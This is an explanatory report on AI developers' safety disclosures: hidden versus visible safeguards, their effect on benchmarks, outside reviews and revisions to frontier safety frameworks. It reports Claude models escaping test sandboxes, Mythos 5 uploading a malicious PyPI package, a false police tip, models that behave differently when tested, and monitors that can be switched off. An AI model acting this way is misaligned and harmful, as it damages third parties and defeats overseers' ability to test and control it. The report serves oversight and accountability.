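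Calvin was looking at what Anthropic had committed to do, while Amodei was looking at what it had done. The Mythos delay supports Amodei's argument, because Anthropic held the model back for months after dropping its old promise. Mowshowitz agrees that the nine decisions were costly, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. But a company whose leaders care about safety might have delayed the model regardless of what it had published. For the pressure argument to hold, disclosure must influence companies whose leaders care less, and all of Amodei's examples come from his own company.

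Calvin's position also has a weakness. The old promise looked firm until February, when Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels at which it would have been hardest to keep. A promise that a developer can cancel on its own is not much safer than a goal, though it does give outsiders a clearer moment to object.

On 30 November, nearly six weeks after the exchange, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company was again holding models back, but this time it announced the decision after making it. Reporters and recruits can now ask every other leading developer whether it will do the same. The pause also gives those developers time to catch up, which is the danger Anthropic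 cited in February when it dropped the promise. To hold Anthropic to the pause, outsiders need to know which models it covers and what must be ready before releases resume.

### How other developers explain their changes

In April 2025, with version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

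On this view, disclosure is meant to slow the weakening of safeguards. OpenAI would have to tell its staff and customers that it was lowering a safeguard because a competitor had, which would be embarrassing. But every other developer would also learn from the announcement that the standard had dropped. If the public blamed only the company that lowered its safeguard first, OpenAI and the developers after it could do the same with little damage to their reputations.

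Google DeepMind presents the revisions to its Frontier Safety Framework as lessons learned. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version on 22 September 2025, crediting experience with earlier versions and work with outside experts. The new version added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and extended the company's safety reviews to large internal uses of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. On 17 April 2026 the company added a note to the same page about version 3.1, which introduced a lower tier of capability levels to spot less extreme risks sooner.

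All of these are additions, which companies rarely need pressure to announce. Flynn and colleagues also wrote that they had "sharpened" the definitions of the existing thresholds, which could mean a stricter rule or a narrower one. The argument that disclosure puts pressure on developers depends on their announcing a narrower rule as plainly as a new one.

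## Should users be told when a safeguard acts?

Anthropic's leaders count on pressure from people who read a developer's documents or hear about them in the news. Most users do neither, so they depend on being told at the time of use. Fable 5's limits on AI development at first gave no such notice. Anthropic had a better reason for leaving it out than many critics acknowledged, but that reason justifies hiding a safeguard only briefly, while the developer builds a more robust one.

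### What a user can do with notice

Suppose a graduate student asks Fable 5 why her experiment with a small language model keeps crashing, and a classifier wrongly flags the question as work on a rival to Claude. If she uses Anthropic's API, the refusal includes a category, here "frontier_llm", and usually a sentence of explanation, according to Anthropic's programming guide *Refusals and fallback*. She can then reword the question or try another model. With the hidden version of the safeguard, she might have spent a week acting on a weakened answer.

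The notice is easier to miss if she has arranged for a substitute model to take over refused requests. After a handover, Anthropic may send later questions in that conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour, and those answers lack the marker that shows a handover. The substitute's name is in the response, but a program that checks only for the marker will miss the change of model. Some refusals have no category.

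Notifying users also helps the developer find mistakes. The writer who asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" could complain in print because he saw the switch to a weaker model. If the safeguard had been hidden, he might have had only a vague sense that the model was bad at biology. Anthropic can check a sample of flagged conversations itself, but its reviewers can't always tell what a user was trying to do.

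Formal appeals have a limited role. Anthropic's appeals page offers a form to people whose accounts it has banned, a review to organisations it has put on hold, and an email address to anyone who thinks it warned them by mistake. In November 2026 it cautioned that replies were taking longer than normal. These remedies deal with penalties on an account. For a single refused question, the usual remedy is to try again, though Anthropic tells programmers to contact support if it keeps refusing a request because it mistakes it for an attempt to extract the model's private reasoning.

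Few people would wait days for a ruling on one crashing program, so a second model is more useful to them than a right of appeal. But Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their whole account pass certain thresholds. If false positives count towards those thresholds, customers need to see them as they happen so that they can contest the warning.

People who expect to trigger a filter repeatedly can ask for permission in advance. Anthropic has several tiers of approved access for cybersecurity work and bans some activities, such as extortion and election interference, in all of them. A classifier may still block work that approved users are allowed to do. Without notice, those users could not tell that their approval had failed to take effect.

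### Trust in all the other answers

A hidden safeguard also harms users whose answers it leaves unchanged, because they can't tell that their answers are unaffected. If a developer secretly weakens 300 answers in a million, no reader can distinguish those from the other 999,700. Lambert argued in Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without his being told is "categorically misaligned AI". He also worried about models going further and secretly manipulating a workplace because they judge the work unsafe, though he stressed that Anthropic had not taken this step.

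*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, develops this worry. Claude's Constitution, which guides the model's training, says Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (deliberately doing worse than it could). But training shapes only the model, and in June Anthropic added a system around the model that could push Claude into roughly the behaviour the Constitution rules out, without changing the Constitution.

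Forethought points out that a developer could use the same mechanism to make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or to make an impartial one favour a particular government. The developer could apply the change only to one political party or one person, and reverse it quickly. Governments might pressure AI companies to do such things, as they have pressured social media companies to promote or hide certain kinds of speech. Nobody has shown that a developer has done any of this, but outsiders would find it very hard to detect.

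Forethought therefore wants developers to promise not to use undisclosed interventions that alter or degrade answers in selected cases. It also wants them to disclose any interventions they do use in a prominent place, rather than in an obscure section of a model card. An employee who discovered a breach of the promise would then have good grounds to report it. Forethought admits that such a pledge gives rather weak protection until outsiders can verify it. Notice to users still depends on some such pledge, because the absence of a warning reassures a user only if she believes that the developer shows one every time it intervenes.

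By late November 2026 some users did not believe this. In *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, Pearl (2026) reported for Gizmodo on a wave of accusations that Claude was damaging people's work, especially in machine learning. Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor according to his LinkedIn page, wrote that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". He had built a tool named DoNotSabotage to send the work to rival models instead.

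Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied the next day that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time", meaning while the model is in use. He added that the company had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reported the denial to general readers in India.

These complaints are poor evidence of sabotage. Schirano said that Claude would admit to "a mistake" without explaining it, but a model can apologize whether or not it did anything wrong. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, doubted the accusations and argued that such apologies prove nothing. He also thought that models can look as if they are working against the user when they take steps nobody asked for. The complaints are decent evidence of distrust, however. More than five months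 after Anthropic withdrew the hidden limits of June, Breunig wrote that people at the leading edge of AI have little trust in the company, and he blamed this largely on those limits.

Anthropic's disclosures about Fable 5.2 may have added to the suspicion. In the launch post, which Breunig quotes, the company said it had held back the model's progress in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. In areas such as kernel optimisation (making the small programs that run on AI chips faster), Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5. The announcement was much more prominent than a disclosure on page 13 of a system card, and it gave users a true reason to expect disappointing answers.

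A skill that the model never fully learned is missing from every answer, so the developer has no single event to report at the time of use, as it would when a classifier acts on a request. It can disclose this kind of limit only in a document. An engineer who gets poor advice about kernels may be seeing the effect of training, excessive caution or an ordinary error, but if she believes Arbus, she can at least rule out a hidden intervention.

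### What outside testers can measure

Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI, has pointed out that hidden safeguards also make outside tests hard to interpret. An invented example shows why. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks in a test. A hidden safeguard acts on 30% of the tasks, and the model solves only 20% of those. The tester observes

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%.

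A weaker model with no safeguard that solved 48% of all tasks would get the same score. The tester can't distinguish the two, so she may understate the model's ability. A developer or legislator deciding how urgently to prepare for dangerous models would then be using a score that is 12 points too low.

If the developer flags each affected task, the tester can score those tasks separately. She finds 60% success on the tasks the safeguard didn't affect and 20% on the others, so the cause of the low score is obvious.

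But this works neatly only because the two groups were equally difficult. Safeguards tend to act on advanced work in difficult subjects, so suppose the flagged tasks are harder, but the model's underlying ability on the whole test is still 60%.

| Tasks | Share of the test | Success without the safeguard | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| Flagged | 30% | 46% | 20% |
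| All | 100% | 60% | about 52% |

The tester sees only the last column. If she discards the flagged tasks and reports 66%, she overrates the model by six points. If she attributes the whole 46-point gap between 66% and 20% to the safeguard, she overstates its effect, which is 26 points. The other 20 come from the difficulty of the tasks. To find the missing column, she needs a version of the model with the safeguard off, which only the developer can give her.

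Without that, she can run a different model on both groups to see whether the flagged tasks are harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, has figures that allow a rough check of this kind. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5's visible safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of those same tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the whole test, which suggests that the flagged tasks were no harder for it than the rest. When the safeguards handed the work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%.

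Testers also have to decide how to score flagged questions. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and once counting each refusal as a failure. The overall score hardly changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The first method measures what a customer gets if she accepts help from Opus, and the second measures what she gets from Fable 5 alone. Neither measures the underlying model's ability, which matters most for judging danger.

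Artificial Analysis, another tester, published a single blended score, in which Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks. Anyone who read only that score would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had been testing. Anthropic can also adjust its classifiers at any time, so a score taken with them running may soon be out of date. Notice doesn't remove these difficulties, but it lets a careful tester see them, whereas with the hidden limits she would not have known that a safeguard had affected her results.

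### The argument for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic's defence of the hidden limits, as Willison reproduces it, is that a visible flag helps people get past a classifier by showing them whether each attempt has failed. If the classifier covers a narrow set of requests, they will eventually find where its coverage ends. To stop them, the developer has to cover a wider set, which includes more harmless requests. A hidden safeguard gives them no clear signal, so a narrow classifier may keep working.

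Even a broad classifier with a low error rate can make more false flags than correct ones, because almost all requests are harmless. Suppose that 300 requests in a million are the kind the developer wants to stop. A broad classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest makes 270 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so nearly four in five of the requests it flags are harmless. A narrow classifier that the developer can use only if it stays hidden might catch 80% of the targeted requests and wrongly flag 0.01% of the rest.

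| In a million requests | Broad and visible | Narrow and hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted requests caught, out of 300 | 270 | 240 |
| Harmless requests flagged | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 21% | 71% |

On these figures, hiding the safeguard looks attractive because it spares 900 innocent users in exchange for 30 missed requests. Anthropic's experience fits the general pattern. When it replaced the hidden limits, Anthropic wrote in the revised system card that it had prioritized its classifiers' robustness and coverage so it could launch sooner, and would work on their precision (the share of flags that are correct) afterwards.

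A hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one, though. Suppose a visible one wastes five minutes while the user rewords the question or switches models, and a hidden one wastes an eight-hour working day because the user trusts a bad answer and has to undo the result. A thousand visible false positives would then waste about 83 hours, while a hundred hidden ones would waste 800. With these numbers, hiding saves time only if the average hidden false positive wastes less than 50 minutes. That might hold for casual questions. It is unlikely for engineers training models, who were the users most exposed to the limits in June, because one bad suggestion can spoil an expensive run.

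The developer may also be wrong about how many harmless requests a hidden classifier flags. Anthropic expected very few, but the users best placed to correct that estimate could not have known that the classifier had flagged their requests.

Anthropic's choices elsewhere weaken the argument further. The company made its filters for biology and cybersecurity visible, even though it feared catastrophic misuse in both areas and would have had good reason to hide them if hiding made safeguards much stronger. It had been developing classifiers against biological weapons for well over a year, whereas its limits on AI development were new, so a lack of time explains the difference better than any general advantage of secrecy. A lack of time is a reason to hide a safeguard for the few weeks or months it takes to build a visible one, or else to delay the launch.

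By September 2026, Anthropic was measuring "low volumes of false positives" for the visible safeguard on AI development, according to its guide for programmers. It therefore took about three months to get from the June warning about more false positives to a result it was happy with. The phrase offers limited reassurance, because a thousand false flags in a million requests is also a low volume, and most flagged users in the invented example were innocent. The share of flags that are wrong would be more useful to a flagged user, but Anthropic does not give that figure in the guide.

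Anthropic also has a way to discourage probing without hiding anything. It charges for refusals in three categories (biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning), even when the model has produced no output. It says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. Refusals for cybersecurity are free unless the model has already begun to answer. At the June price of $10 for a million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text), a refused request of 400 tokens costs less than half a cent, and 100,000 of them cost $400, which a rival AI company would barely notice. The student with the crashing program would pay almost nothing for a mistaken refusal, but she would then pay again for the answer from the substitute model.

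### Which details help someone evade a safeguard

Security engineers have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A leaked key is much easier to replace than a leaked design. The rule also lets honest experts find a design's faults before an enemy does.

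Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, applies only partly to classifiers, because they have no key. A classifier learns an imperfect boundary between dangerous and harmless requests, and someone who knew exactly where that boundary ran could look for gaps in it. It is sensible to keep some of that detail private, as long as the safeguard would still largely work if the detail leaked. Banks similarly tell customers when they have declined a payment but keep their fraud rules private.

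So it matters which fact the developer is withholding. The last column below gives Anthropic's practice for its visible safeguard on AI development.

| Fact | Value to an honest user | Value to an evader | Anthropic's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard exists | Can choose a product with open eyes | Little | Published |
| It acted on this request | Can reword, complain or switch | Considerable, over many attempts | Shown |
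| Its category | Knows which remedy to try | Little, since they know what they asked | Shown |
| Its exact trigger | Could avoid false positives | Greatest | Described only in broad terms |
| Its method | Needs to know if another model answered | Some | Names the substitute model; does not publish the full routing |

In June Anthropic withheld only one of these facts, whether the safeguard had acted on a given request, and it was the one its honest users needed most. Anthropic's argument about probing does apply to that fact, since an evader can learn something from every flag. But the evaders it worried about most were rival developers, who, unlike a student working alone, have the staff and money to test systematically for weakened answers. Rivals might still have struggled, because someone who has never seen Fable 5's full-strength answers has little to compare the weakened ones with.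 Hiding the flag would have slowed them by an unknown amount, but it was certain to leave honest users worse off.

Category labels can also mislead. In its guide, Anthropic defines the AI development category as requests that could help build competing models, which its commercial terms restrict. That definition omits the risk of speeding up AI development, which Anthropic gives as its main reason in the system card. A programmer who looks up the category could reasonably conclude that the limit exists to protect Anthropic's business. Short notices have to leave things out, but many users will never see any other explanation.

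While testing unreleased models, researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), they announced that they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they did not name any affected algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact timeline of the discoveries.

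Keeping the methods secret protects people outside Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone who learned the methods might attack systems whose owners have not yet moved to newer standards, and the two companies do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Announcing the safeguards warns security researchers that some of their legitimate questions may now be refused, and it gives attackers almost no help, since they would discover the safeguards at their first refusal.

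In defending their search for such weaknesses, the companies wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They were writing about cryptography, but the standard also suits safeguards, and Anthropic already applies it when it pays outsiders to attack its biological classifiers. Outsiders can't easily test a filter if they never learn when it has acted. The companies did not say in their statement what a user will see when one of the new cryptography safeguards stops a request, so it is unclear whether those safeguards will meet the standard.

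## The view that disclosure proves little without outside checks

Sceptics think outsiders learn little more from a published description than what the developer says it has built, even when the developer is honest. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a well-known version of this argument about algorithms in general, before any AI developer had a safety framework.

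Ananny and Crawford argued that calls for transparency assume that people who can see a system will understand it, and that people who understand it can control it. Either assumption can be wrong. When Google's Photos app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the software but still could not say exactly where the fault lay. An organisation that has to open its records can release so many that nobody finds the damaging ones. Exposure also has little effect on a company that can safely ignore it. Ananny and Crawford wanted people to examine the people and institutions around the code as well as the code itself.

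A failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 fits this advice closely. The company introduced its classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and that most could hold open-ended conversations. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so someone who examined only the classifiers would have found nothing wrong with them.

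Disclosure also needs readers who can judge what they are told. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom*, argued that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Safety documents have only a small critical audience. Anthropic's August Risk Report is 186 pages long, and even a diligent reader like Mowshowitz apologised in advance for misreading parts of it.

Disclosure can still be useful. Ananny and Crawford accept that seeing inside a system can prompt further investigation, but they question how much an outsider can conclude from that alone.

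### Four things a document cannot prove

Someone who reads a company's description of a safeguard still doesn't know whether the safeguard exists as described, works, covers models that only the company's staff use, or has changed since.

In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on its new safeguards that covered the classifiers, later monitoring of conversations, access controls and the bug bounty. The classifiers existed, but they were missing from one route to the models, the contractor platforms. To find the gap, an outsider would have needed a list of every route and permission to send test requests through each one. A single request that should have triggered the classifiers could then have exposed the gap in the first week.

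Anthropic looked for harm afterwards by having Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent through the platforms in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 were deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring, but the result depends on how often Sonnet 5 missed misuse. To estimate that, an outsider would need to read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

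A safeguard can run everywhere and still fail to stop a determined attacker. To judge whether it works, outsiders need results from testers who have nothing to gain from a good score, along with the number of attempts those testers made. Suppose testers try 300 independent jailbreaks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the testers can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would expect ten successes. Real attackers also learn from each failure, which improves their chances.

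The success of Anthropic's automated system for finding jailbreaks is useful evidence, but Anthropic ran and graded the contest itself. Safeguards trained into a model are also difficult to test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might refuse a request in a test and comply with it afterwards. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own August assessment and says its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

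Outsiders can probe a public model, but they can't probe Anthropic's Model 2. Anthropic uses it internally and has no plan to release it, and it appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web adds that the model has not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must cover an internal model in a risk report if it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also publish an analysis of such a model within 30 days, but the 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination.

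Anthropic described its monitoring of internal models in enough detail for Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, to find weaknesses. One of its two main monitors samples a quarter of the potentially consequential actions that models take through common coding tools. Further filtering leaves roughly 50 cases a week, which researchers read. Anthropic admits that the system misses some use and can be switched off in simple ways. A METR staff member who attacked the monitoring found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz pointed out that this is less comforting than it sounds, because the company already knew of worse ones. An outsider checking the coverage would need a list of the internal models, logs of their actions, and a chance to question the people who run them.

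Even a correct description goes out of date. Anthropic's August report covers the period up to 15 July, and readers may have to wait for the next one to learn of later changes. A safeguard can also lapse without anyone deciding to change it. In spring 2026 a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks those models included Mythos Preview, with no classifier blocking biological requests. An outside tip alerted Anthropic in April, and it closed the route that day and described the episode in its report four months later. Readers can compare two versions of a document, but to know that a safeguard has stayed the same, they would need dated records of the settings or repeated tests at times the developer doesn't choose.

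### Scores for the documents

The most thorough assessment of safety frameworks measures what companies promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) carried out the assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria derived from practice in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed every score.

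Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The table shows the four equally weighted parts of the assessment. Its last column gives the score of a hypothetical framework that combines the best existing text on each criterion.

| Part of the assessment | Median | Best company | Best text combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
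| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows that the median company could triple its score by adopting promises its competitors have already made. A company can hardly call those promises impractical, which largely answers the objection that it may be unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage.

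The worst gaps are in basic matters. Almost no company commits to looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Seven scored zero on internal audit. On the risk of people losing control of an AI system, companies mostly describe research they hope to do.

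Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they took each framework at face value, so a company could earn marks for a capability threshold set too high to be useful or for a promise it later broke. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, not the version that dropped the promise to hold back models. Rankings also depend on what the assessor counts. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

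The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere compile, scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to about 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also added new questions. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, one of the company reports behind the index, Anthropic says it acquires data through web crawling, its own products, licensing and human annotation, and also generates data itself. This is useful to know, but the index does not involve inspecting the data.

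IBM scored 95 for openness, far above the leading AI labs, in the same month that METR listed it as having only summarised its existing safety practices. An openness score does not measure safety, and neither the score nor METR's listing involved testing any safeguards.

### What outside testers and reviewers see

Some developers let outside bodies test a model before release and summarise the results in its system card. METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have both run such tests for leading developers. These tests are better evidence than the developer's own description because the testers can try things the developer didn't think of. But the developer decides which version the testers get, how long they have it and which safeguards are on. Readers also need to know whether the testers approved the summary or published their own.

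Outside reviewers of a risk report start from the developer's reasoning, and they can ask for the evidence behind it. Anthropic (2025) tried this with a pilot report, letting METR see all the text cut from the public version and asking for comments on the cuts. For the February 2026 report, METR reviewed the section on automated AI research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reader with only the public text could not have asked those questions. METR (2026) published both its original review, in May, and an updated one, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed.

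METR had less information for its next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It worked only from the internal version of the August report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. Readers can therefore trust this review about as much as they trust METR. A veto is still a bad arrangement, because readers would not know if a review had been suppressed.

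In its policy, Anthropic promises better terms for a full external review. The company may withhold only what the law or the protection of its legal rights requires. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. They must also say whether any cuts in the public version bear on their disagreements with the company. But the August report did not trigger this process, because Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research and its Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for a review.

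The checker with the best access was a Claude model, Mythos 5. Anthropic let it look through internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. After a 24-minute review, the model described the section as candid and largely faithful, but wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also wrote that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' behavior, when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair but published the report without addressing them.

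Anthropic deserves credit for printing the objections. But the reviewer with the most access was Anthropic's own product, and the independent reviewers had only a document to work from. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the missing incident would have changed the independent reviewers' view of the risk. The February report has a similar gap because Anthropic removed an entire appendix. An outside reviewer who had read the missing material could at least say publicly whether it mattered.

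### Waiting for the developer to report

Outsiders depend most on the developer when something goes wrong. Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that should have been sealed off from the internet. It found the first three cases in a review of 141,006 test runs. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic began looking only after similar events at OpenAI, and asked how sure Anthropic could be that it would notice the next case.

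By September, Anthropic had identified four incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company had searched about 481 million of its own transcripts and that one outside partner had built all four faulty tests. Involving another organisation therefore does not guarantee care. UK government testers had reported a separate incident that was not among the four. Outsiders could not have carried out Anthropic's search because they do not hold the transcripts.

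The next disclosure came on 9 October, in a report that Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*; both October 2026).

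Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, and the police had marked the AI model's tip as spam. The delay is more troubling than the tip. The police had the message throughout, but presumably could not have known that an AI model had sent it. A rule requiring Anthropic to report incidents at once would have removed only part of the delay, because the company first had to notice what its model had done. Shortening the rest requires someone to check the logs as they come in.

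Supporters of disclosure can fairly reply that critics know about these failures because Anthropic published them. Anthropic rated one risk "very low" in its February report, then corrected the rating to "low" in August because the earlier report had left out the contractor platforms. A company that had never published a rating would have had nothing to correct. Mowshowitz was sceptical of risk reports at first but now says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to. He adds the condition that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst.

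Partial disclosures also let outsiders ask more precise questions than they otherwise could. After the first three break-ins, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, wrote to Anthropic about the company's own figure of 141,006 runs. It asked which models and dates those runs covered, and whether the company could now say that there had been no other incidents.

Publishing raw evidence is better still. Anthropic released the transcript of its most worrying case, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The model kept writing that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic thought the evidence against this was clear, and the model still attacked when Anthropic edited the transcript to make the danger plainer. Readers who think Anthropic judged the model too harshly or too kindly can use the transcript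 to argue their case.

But admitting failures can make a company look worse than its rivals. The Next Web found that none of Anthropic's rivals had published a comparable account of failures in their own safeguards. A ranking of developers by the lapses they had admitted would put Anthropic near the bottom, which could encourage other companies to keep quiet. Outside checks on every developer would weaken that incentive, because a company could no longer appear to have a clean record just by staying silent.

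### Evaluators inside the company, and who appoints them

In autumn 2026, Amodei promised employee-like access to embedded outside evaluators, who work inside the company. In November he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with them. METR's reviewers did not have this access for the August report because METR had agreed to review it before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. They expect different terms in future.

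Evaluators of this kind could address all four gaps in a published description by asking for the list of routes to a model, running their own attacks, finding out which models staff are using, and returning a month later to see what had changed. They would still have to know where to look. Anthropic's own employees had at least as much access, and they missed the contractor platforms for eleven months. The company concluded that it was now more likely to have other, similar problems that it didn't know about. Evaluators have an advantage over employees because they bring different assumptions and have no launch date to meet.

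Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence "advocated similar steps across the industry". If the accord only advocates these steps, each developer can still decide how much an evaluator sees and when to end the arrangement. Evaluators will also need freedom to publish, because if they report only to management, the public must still rely on the company's account, even if the evaluators can see everything.

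The value of an outside review depends as much on who chooses and pays the reviewers as on what they can see. Anthropic chooses its external reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Anthropic's policy bars reviewing organisations with a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers with family or romantic ties to anyone there. Anthropic also says reviewers' revenue and success should not depend "entirely" on it and similar companies. This is a weak test of independence, since an organisation earning 90% of its income from AI developers would pass it.

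Experts in this work are scarce, so some conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its safety framework and then ranked that framework third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and they publish the reasoning behind every score so that readers can look for favouritism. A government tester such as the UK AI Security Institute doesn't need a developer's fees, but it needs the developer's cooperation to see unreleased models. Amodei wants future legislation to cover both auditing and embedded evaluators. If the law let each developer choose its own evaluators, they would soon learn that being strict gets them fewer invitations.

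## How much of a framework's revision readers can see

Anyone can compare two versions of a public safety framework, whereas an outsider needs the developer's cooperation to inspect its safeguards. Developers expect to revise these frameworks, and METR lists plans for updating among the frameworks' common elements. But comparing two long policies line by line is slow, so most readers rely on the developer's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or a blog post.

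In *Silent Revision*, Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much those accounts leave out. Someone who read only the accounts would have learned clearly of about 36% of the material changes, found a vague pointer to another 34%, and seen no sign of the remaining 30%. The finding that accounts omit a great deal is fairly solid, but there is much thinner evidence that developers are quieter about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one.

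### Tracing each commitment

Zhu collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers. Thirty-one are labelled versions, nine are files that a developer replaced without changing the label, and three are Korean copies of Naver's framework. Seven of the developers have made a total of 19 revisions, and Zhu traced twelve of these in full. Eight of those twelve came with an account of the changes, written as prose or a list. The other four, all xAI's, came with none.

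The study compares individual commitments, meaning any statements in which a developer commits itself to a practice, however weakly. "We will test", "we may test" and "we test" all count, and Zhu considers "we test" as strong as "we will test". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Commitments that appear only in the newer version count as additions. Zhu identified 710 commitments across the twelve comparisons.

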